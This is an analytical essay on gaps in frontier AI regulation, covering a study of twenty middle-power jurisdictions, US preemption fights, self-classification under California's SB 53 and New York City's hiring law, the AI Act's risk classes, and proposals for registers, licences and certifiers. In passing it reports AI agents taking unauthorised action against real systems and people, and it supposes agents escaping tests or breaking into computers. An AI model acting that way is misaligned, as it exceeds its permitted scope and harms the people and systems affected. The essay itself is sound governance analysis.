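Brazil is one of many places where people use frontier models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined 19 such countries and the EU. None hosted a company that had trained a model above California's compute threshold.

Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and kept the 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that met fixed criteria. An AI model helped extract the provisions, and a researcher checked them against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

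The study covers four areas:

- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and the means of detecting breaches
- reporting of serious incidents.

Every jurisdiction except South Africa had something in at least one area. Only half had binding law of their own, as the table below shows.

| Binding law on general-purpose AI, 30 July 2026 | Jurisdictions |
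|---|---|
| Risk duties on developers across the whole economy | EU, South Korea |
| Only in particular fields, such as elections, courts or online safety | Australia, Brazil, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
| Other binding rules, but no duty on developers to assess their models | Canada, India, Peru, Singapore |
| None of their own, but EU law applies | France, Germany |
| None at national level | Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates |

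Only two of the twenty jurisdictions have binding risk duties for developers across AI as a whole, while four have binding law only in particular fields. When guidance is counted as well as law, ten jurisdictions had at least one document for a single sector, and the other ten relied entirely on documents about AI in general.

Even the EU and South Korea would treat some models differently. Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be in the EU's stricter tier but not Korea's. A model must also meet two further tests to fall in Korea's tier. The study is inconsistent about whether Korea makes developers evaluate their models. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU does, but its findings count Article 30 of Korea's AI law as such a requirement.

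Regulating AI sector by sector has advantages. A financial regulator, for example, already knows the banks it supervises and can punish them, so even its informal guidance carries weight. But a duty borrowed from another field usually still applies only to the events it was written for. If an AI agent escaped from a test without exposing personal data, interrupting a service or causing a suspicious payment, a country that relied on its data protection, cybersecurity and money-laundering rules might never receive a report. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty on a developer to report a serious incident.

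These findings describe the legal form of the rules, which can be misleading. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also based their criteria partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete.

### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has many policies on AI but almost no law that applies to developers. The same study counted 44 relevant provisions in 16 British documents. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

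Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and knows more about them than most regulators do. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. But it has no statutory mandate, which makes this a gap in classification rather than enforcement. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot order them to change a model that does badly.

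The study excluded China because it hosts frontier developers. China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If such a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

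Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The measures therefore do not cover a model still in research, or one that a company's engineers use every day but only internally. China's rules are clearer on this point than the AI Act, whose treatment of internal models is disputed. Separate ethics rules still require expert review of some Chinese research projects, including work on certain highly autonomous systems.

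### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US federal government has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law for AI.

The first big attempt to block state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

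An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still influence state legislation. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that the state's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such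 power.

Congress has moved towards narrower proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, proposed keeping any state law more protective than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely.

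#### What an override would leave uncovered

The 2025 ban would have blocked most state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. Later versions made an exception for "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. People harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, and states could enforce their consumer protection laws. But no American law would require developers to publish safety frameworks or send officials regular summaries of the risks from unreleased models.

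The original FRONTIER Act could leave a gap for small but dangerous models. Its federal duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while its limit on state rules refers to "artificial intelligence developers". If courts read that phrase broadly, a company with a small but dangerous model would have no federal duties under the bill, and states could not add new duties on the same subjects.

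Trahan's proposal would avoid much of this, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a federal law required developers to report every break-in by a model within 15 days, while a state required a report within 72 hours but only if someone was hurt. The state's deadline is stricter but its law covers fewer incidents, so a judge could reasonably find either law more protective.

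The industry's main argument for an override is the cost of obeying many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, also pointed to states that require age checks while restricting the data companies need to perform them, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

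Conflicts like that are a good reason for national rules on those subjects. They are a weaker reason to remove the frontier laws, because only three states have them and the three laws are very similar. LawAI agrees that the federal government would ideally lead on frontier development, which crosses state lines, but argues that Congress should displace state law only where it has put a federal policy in place. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, it stopped states from regulating fares and routes but left alone their laws on airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage.

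### Whether one strict market is enough

Gaps between countries would matter less if developers followed the rules of the strictest large market everywhere they operated. This happened to some extent with the EU's data protection law, because companies that had rebuilt their systems for Europe had little reason to keep a version with weaker protections for other customers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises opposing views on whether AI will follow the same pattern. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, which costs little once the model exists. He sees a possible exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice already apply to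 the model itself, and that the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

Both can be right because they describe different duties. If a developer trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons in order to satisfy the Commission, users in Kenya get the same protection. But the Kenyan government does not receive the developer's risk assessment, and it has no right to be told if the model breaks into a computer in Nairobi.

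CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found the same four basic measures in all of them, including a published safety framework. This similarity does not settle the matter, because CSIS also describes governments and companies as influencing each other, and lawmakers may have copied some of these measures from what developers were already doing.

A strict market also has no influence over a developer that stays out of it. Experts consulted for the mapping said Switzerland has few AI rules of its own because it relies on the AI Act's effects abroad. That works while developers want European customers. If a company released a model in Switzerland and withheld it from the EU, the Swiss would have the model without the European safeguards. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would have no customers for it in any market, so the threat of losing customers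 could not change its behaviour.

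## Who decides that a developer is in a category, and how well it is done

A law that covers a developer on paper has no effect until someone decides that the developer fits its definitions. The fourth premise of the argument that AI developers escape oversight is that nobody independent makes or checks this decision. Under California's SB 53, for example, each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the computing and revenue thresholds, and no official has to agree.

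### Four ways to assign a category

| Method | Who decides | Error it tends to produce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The firm | Firms that belong in the stricter category stay out of it | California's SB 53 |
| Registration | The firm, by adding itself to an official list | Officials overlook firms that never sign up | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Designation | The regulator | Officials act late, or miss models they know too little about | The European Commission's power over models below its compute threshold |
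| Certification | An outside body, which the firm usually pays | The certifier is too generous to its client | Private societies that check ship designs |

A firm that classifies itself knows its product better than any official, and the decision costs the state nothing. But a firm usually saves money by being in the lenient category, so it has a reason to resolve any doubt in its own favour. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, explains that a cautious company may instead follow a rule that does not apply to it, to be safe or to improve its reputation. One employer in the study published the audit the law requires but added a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered.

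Under a registration duty, the firm still decides whether it has to register, but a wrong decision is easier to prove later because whether it filed the form is a simple matter of fact. To rely less on developers' honesty, Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes requiring business customers to check that a model is registered before using it, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. A developer that stayed off the register would then lose customers even if no official had heard of it. This would not work for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

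Hadfield and two co-authors first proposed such a register in 2023, for models just beyond OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest available. They chose that size because governments knew so little about anything larger, and did not claim that danger began there. As in the registry that Toner and Fist described, developers would report facts about each model without needing approval, and officials would keep the reports confidential. New York's register will contain much less, because it lists companies, not models. If joining a register is optional, as it is for companies that compound drugs in bulk, the worst firms can stay off it.

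Officials can designate a developer without its admission, but only if they know enough about its models. The European Commission, for example, may not know about an efficient model below its compute threshold. Officials also have to defend the decision if the developer contests it, so they will probably start with the clearest cases.

An outside certifier can see the firm's records and is supposed to have no stake in the answer, but the firm often chooses and pays the certifier. *Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 people involved in New York City's audits of hiring software, found that the law did not clearly define an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled the meaning among themselves. Certifiers also examine only the firms that hire them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but a company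 that wrongly thinks it is too small for the law will not hire one.

### The information circle

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts to establish its authority but needs authority to get those facts. This problem is hardest to solve when a developer uses a model only internally.

Suppose a law lets officials demand training records from anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An official suspects that a little-known company has done so, but the company has never released the model. To demand the records, she must show that the company crossed the threshold, but the proof is in those records, so she cannot disprove a denial.

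The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 federal bill, has a similar problem, because officials would have to know which developers to ask for information. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could break the law for years by running a powerful model internally, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

Three duties in the state laws each supply some of the missing facts.

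- **Registration** gives officials names. The official in the example could look for the company among New York's disclosure statements. If she found it, she would still not know which models its staff were using or what those models could do.
- **Whistleblower protection** can give officials facts from inside a company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns, and report back every month on what the company is doing about them. One such employee could tell the state how much computing power a model had used. But that person has to understand that the number matters and risk a career to report it. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found no equivalent protection in New York's law.
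- **Incident reports** tell officials that a model exists and has done something dangerous. In both states the developer must also disclose whether the incident involved internal use. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the report is due within 24 hours. The official learns nothing, however, about a model that has not yet gone wrong.

All of these duties rely on the developer or its staff to come forward. A company that has wrongly decided it is outside the law will not register or report incidents. Its employees might still speak up, so whistleblowing is the most useful of the three when a company has misclassified itself.

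The circle matters much less for the best-known developers, because an official can see that the laws cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without secret records. The harder cases are a well-funded newcomer and a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Even then, the official could ask for help from the FTC, whose section 6(b) power does not depend on whether a company is a frontier developer.

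### Evidence from New York City's hiring law

Few companies train frontier models, so the best evidence on self-classification comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which affects far more businesses. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias each year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law does not ban tools that turn out to be biased.

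Software is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Suppose one gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and the applicant's experience 30% each. The law applies to that employer, but not to one that gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and experience 30%. Applicants cannot see the weights, and an employer that wanted to avoid the audit could quickly change them.

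#### The study of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a longer list, mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for low-wage work. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, and had up to 30 minutes for each employer.

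| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study explains why nobody can know whether 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find it, or be withholding an unflattering result. Employers may also send notices to applicants by email or post, so a notice missing from the website might still have been sent. The researchers use the term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

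The nonprofit Consumer Reports helped the researchers ask the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of them were probably right. One company explained that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. It had not misclassified itself, since it had stopped using software to judge applicants in the city.

The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but *Auditing Work* reports that, according to people in the audit industry, many tools on the market have ratios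 below that.

Several auditors in those interviews had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. These employers knew which category they were in, so they broke the law rather than misclassified themselves. They may have feared that a bad result would invite a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

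Later searches found more audits, but not many. By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Like the earlier percentage, this one is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 500 used a tool that the law covers.

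#### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law over its first two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

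The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

These findings are strong evidence that enforcement is poor, but only weak evidence of misclassification, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies in the sample as employers with published audits. Nearly all of them must therefore have accepted, at least in practice, that the law applied.

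Such a sample leaves out employers that wrongly decide the law does not apply to them. Suppose 100 employers use covered software. Sixty of them make this mistake, and the other 40 publish audits, 20 of which are defective. An inspector who visits only the 40 and makes no errors will find just the 20 defective audits. If the department had all 20 corrected, its records would show full compliance, but 60 employers would still not be complying with the law.

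According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the Comptroller also found that the department did not consistently use expert help from the city's technology office to decide whether a tool was covered, although it had an arrangement to get that help.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) also notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the Comptroller is right, the department could have checked employers' self-classification by asking how much weight they gave to software, and its choice not to ask was an enforcement gap.

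The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including regular monitoring of the annual audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those two steps would have done the most to uncover employers that had wrongly classified themselves.

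That reply may already be out of date. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, has since become commissioner, with a bigger budget and more staff. WilmerHale now advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Sorting AI systems under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the company that builds an AI system usually has to work out the system's risk class. The classes for systems, as opposed to models, depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. The scheme imposes no duties for most of the remaining systems.

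While the Act was still a draft, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) sorted more than 100 systems and put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class. The other 40% were unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. The systems came mostly from industry and from Germany. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the results, warns that the exercise predates an exception that lawmakers added for systems that would otherwise count as high-risk.

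A larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final law to classify 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified each use from the company's website and product material, and lawyers reviewed the results. The study then put each start-up in the class of its riskiest use.

| Class | Start-ups | Share of the 559 classified |
|---|---|---|
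| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Duty to be transparent with users | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Unclear | 69 | Not included |

The unclear cases made up 11% of the 628 start-ups. Some were unclear because the start-up's website gave too little information, and others because the class depended on how a customer would use the product. The high-risk share of the full sample would be about 23% if none of the unclear start-ups were high-risk and about 34% if all of them were.

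The drop in unclear classifications from 40% to 11% does not prove that the law became clearer, since the two studies used different systems and methods. Confident classifications may also be wrong. The appliedAI Institute acknowledges that both the language model and the reviewers could have made mistakes, and the European Commission had not yet published its guidance on high-risk systems.

The study also concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5–15% the Commission predicted in 2021, but the two figures conflict less than they seem to. The Commission estimated a share of AI applications, whereas the study counted start-ups by their riskiest application, and the average start-up had about four. If each of four applications had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one. A start-up's products tend to resemble each other, so the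 real share of applications could well be higher than 7%.

Unlike those two studies, *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) observed a company classifying its own systems. It involved 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers built an online tool that asked a series of questions and then gave a risk class. They watched 11 employees use it on real projects, and another 67 used it alone while the software recorded how long they spent on each question.

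The employees had trouble with the Act's legal definitions and with deciding whether it covered their system. One project estimated voltage in local electricity grids. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, so the system's classification could depend on whether the grid operator used the estimates to prevent accidents or only to plan repairs. An engineer who built the software might not know how the operator used them. Clear explanations and worked examples helped considerably, which suggests that some misclassification comes from confusion rather than a wish to avoid the rules. The study focused on where people struggled, so it does not provide an error rate for companies in general.

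The Commission has since tried to supply such examples in its first draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) calls them the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules. Companies also have more time to use them, because EU negotiators provisionally agreed that month to delay the high-risk duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other products.

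### Compliance with the frontier laws

Developers should find the frontier categories easier to apply, because computing power and revenue are numbers. A company can still miscount the computing power used to generate its synthetic data, but it does not have to decide whether a model "substantially assists" anyone. High rates of error in classifying systems under the hiring law or the AI Act therefore do not imply similar rates among frontier developers. The bigger problem is that outsiders have little information with which to check a developer's answer.

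California has no register of frontier developers, so nobody can calculate what share of them have published the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Anthropic published one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. If another company has no framework on its website, it may be breaking the law, or the law may not apply because the company has too little revenue or has never trained a large enough model. The students who looked for hiring audits had the same difficulty. New York's register will help from January 2027. Until then no company has to file, so a company's absence from the register doesn't show that the law doesn't cover it.

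In the EU, whether a developer has signed the voluntary code of practice is weak evidence of how it is classified. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included 26 companies that had signed the whole code, and xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Several of the 26 were small firms unlikely to train a model anywhere near the systemic-risk threshold. No Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, but that does not exempt its models from the Act.

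The notifications that developers must send the Commission would be better evidence. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Researchers could compare a complete list with their own estimates of training compute and ask about any model that was missing.

The fourth premise is therefore mostly right about the state laws as of December 2026, since no official has to confirm a developer's own answer about whether it is in a category. It is less accurate for the EU, where the Commission can designate a model and reject a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. It explains little about the largest companies in either place, because they can tell without an official that they are frontier developers.

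The best-known allegation under SB 53 was against one of these companies, OpenAI. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting outside the company's control, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

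Nobody in the dispute doubted that SB 53 covered OpenAI, so the case is not evidence that frontier developers misclassify themselves. But OpenAI did classify its model, by deciding which of its framework's risk levels the model belonged in and what that level required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them define and apply the risk levels themselves. Only California's attorney general can ask a court to penalise a company for getting this wrong, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

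## Ways to close the gaps

To keep developers from falling between regulatory categories, legislators can regulate the company instead of the model, make developers register, require them to hold a licence, license private certifiers to check the largest firms, or let officials designate anyone who turns out to be dangerous. Each design closes some of the six kinds of gap (a missing category, an exemption, an omitted hazard, a disputed boundary, a threshold, and self-classification), but most also open another.

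An imaginary Californian company called Alder is a hard case for all of them. It has 80 employees and earns $10 million a year from a small software business. Over the past three years it has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI and used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that finds software flaws as well as any on the market. No customer has used the model, but Alder's engineers use it every day to design the next one. California's SB 53 requires Alder to report critical safety incidents, but because its revenue is low, Alder does not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about the risks from internal use.

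### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to apply to a company based on its characteristics rather than on how it trained a particular model.

1. Every trigger is a proxy. That is no objection in itself, because the law uses proxies all the time, but some proxies are better than others.
2. Training compute is becoming a worse one. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to working longer on each answer. The far smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
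3. Legislators cannot easily keep the definition of training compute up to date. They would have to decide whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or all the computing a model uses if it keeps learning after release. If a regulated model invents a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a small successor, they would also have to decide whether the successor inherits its parent's legal status.
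4. The law cannot yet name dangerous properties directly, because experts disagree about how to measure them and which ones would be alarming. Regulation is partly a way to find this out, so it has to begin before anyone knows the answer.
5. Only five to ten American companies build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Officials can identify these companies without examining any model.

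One proposal would base regulation on a trigger such as a company's total annual spending on AI research or on computing. Most duties would concern the company's overall conduct, though some could still concern particular models. Narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, would stay under other laws.

A spending rule closes the gap that appears when a list omits a hazard, because a company cannot leave the category by changing its training method. It would cover o1-mini, for example, because OpenAI spends so much. But if a small model can match a large one, a small company may be able to build it, and a spending rule would miss that model for much the same reason a compute threshold would. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore works best while the dangerous models come from the biggest spenders.

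Alder spends about $500 million a year on AI. A spending threshold of $400 million would cover it, but a threshold of $1 billion would not. Its lack of customers would make no difference.

#### Spin-offs and harmless spending

A company could try to get under a spending threshold by splitting up. Suppose a developer that spends $2 billion a year moves its research on automated hacking into a new company, sells most of the shares to outside investors and keeps buying the results. The new company spends $150 million a year. Laws usually add together the spending of companies under common control, but the developer no longer controls the new company, so the most dangerous work ends up in the less regulated firm.

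A rule can also cover too many companies. One based only on AI spending would include a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on driver-assistance software, even if the carmaker has never trained a general-purpose model and already answers to a vehicle safety regulator.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) avoids the carmaker problem by combining triggers. Under the July text, a company's revenue and spending determine how heavy its duties are only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

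| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the past 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must pass both tests to move up a tier. Alder has spent enough to be a large frontier developer, but its revenue over the period is only $30 million, so it stays in the lowest tier. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* criticised an earlier draft for the same reason, using the real example of Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the laboratory's value at $32 billion. Like California's revenue test, this one protects few firms that are short of money, and Congress could remove it from the large tier without adding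 any low-spending firms to that tier.

The bill's definitions would also be open to dispute. It counts spending "attributable to" developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers has to divide their cost between the two. If the company spends $1.6 billion on chips and attributes 60% to development, the total is $960 million and it falls outside the large tier. If it attributes 65%, the total is $1.04 billion and it falls inside. The company's own engineers would supply this percentage, whereas total spending comes from audited accounts.

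The July definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only control through an intermediary, so a subsidiary that a developer owns directly might not count as one. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a few words would correct it.

### Registers

Hadfield's proposed register would list models, while New York's register and the FRONTIER Act's list companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act requires large developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who publishes the list. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that these developers must disclose their ultimate owners.

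If a law required every developer to register any model whose training crossed a compute threshold, Alder would have to tell officials that its model exists, even with no customers for it. The FRONTIER Act's register would not include Alder, because Alder is not a large developer.

A register makes self-classification easier to check because officials can compare the list with other evidence. The best independent evidence about Alder is its use of chips. On the European Commission's assumptions, training its model would take about 15 months on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Whoever owns the data centre would notice a customer of that size. If the owner also had to report it, officials would learn about Alder even if Alder never filed a form.

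However, registration does not subject a company to any safety standard. Officials may even become less vigilant once a company is on a list, as some states did with compounding pharmacies that called themselves "FDA-registered". A register supplies the missing facts about which companies belong in a category, but Congress would still have to attach duties to that category.

### Licences

A licensing law has to specify what a developer needs permission to do. The usual candidates are training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it.

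Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would supply the missing category for developers that sell their models, but Alder would never have to apply for permission because it has nothing to release.

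Licensing at release could also make internal use more attractive. If approval takes four months, the developer has paid for a model it cannot yet sell, and the obvious use for it is the company's own research. During those months, the model may have more access to code and computers than any customer would give it.

A licence to train would reach Alder earlier, but officials would not yet have a model to test. They would have to judge the company's plans, such as how it will protect the weights, which tests it will run during training and who can stop the run. A licence for internal use would come later, when officials could test the model, and the two licences can be combined. In an outline of possible legislation on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally. Common Dreams'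 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. For Alder, that wait would fall just before its engineers handed their research to the model.

Amodei said Anthropic already does many of the things in his outline. That is evidence that a company can do them, but it also means complying with the rules would take less work for Anthropic than for a newcomer.

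#### What happens when the reviewers run out of time

Any system of advance review needs enough reviewers. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before deployment. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If it did not finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

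The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in a proposal for reviews by CAISI, the federal office that tests models. It argues that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the office has the staff and tools to keep up.

Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and each review occupies one team for 60 days. Three teams can finish about 18 reviews a year, so six models are released unexamined, and developers may learn to submit theirs in the busiest month. If the law made all 24 wait for an answer, none would be released unexamined, but the queue would grow by six models every year. Congress can choose whether understaffing exposes the public to unexamined models or delays developers, but only a bigger budget would fix the understaffing.

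#### Licensing the company itself

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies, much as the federal government charters national banks. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

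Alder would need a charter whether or not it released anything, so the framework supplies the missing category. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company". Thousands of other businesses might therefore need charters too, and which ones would is open to dispute. A hospital chain that trains its own software to read X-rays, for example, could reasonably ask whether it counts.

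### Private certifiers under public supervision

Officials can also license private organisations to check developers. The FRONTIER Act calls these independent verification organisations, and its July version works in four steps.

1. An organisation applies to the Under Secretary. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would assess a developer.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed organisation, which can see the developer's unredacted records at any time.
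3. The organisation judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. This means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.
4. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

This goes further than the annual audit the bill requires of every large developer, because a verifier has to decide whether a company's safety promises are good enough. An ordinary auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily, as long as its framework met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

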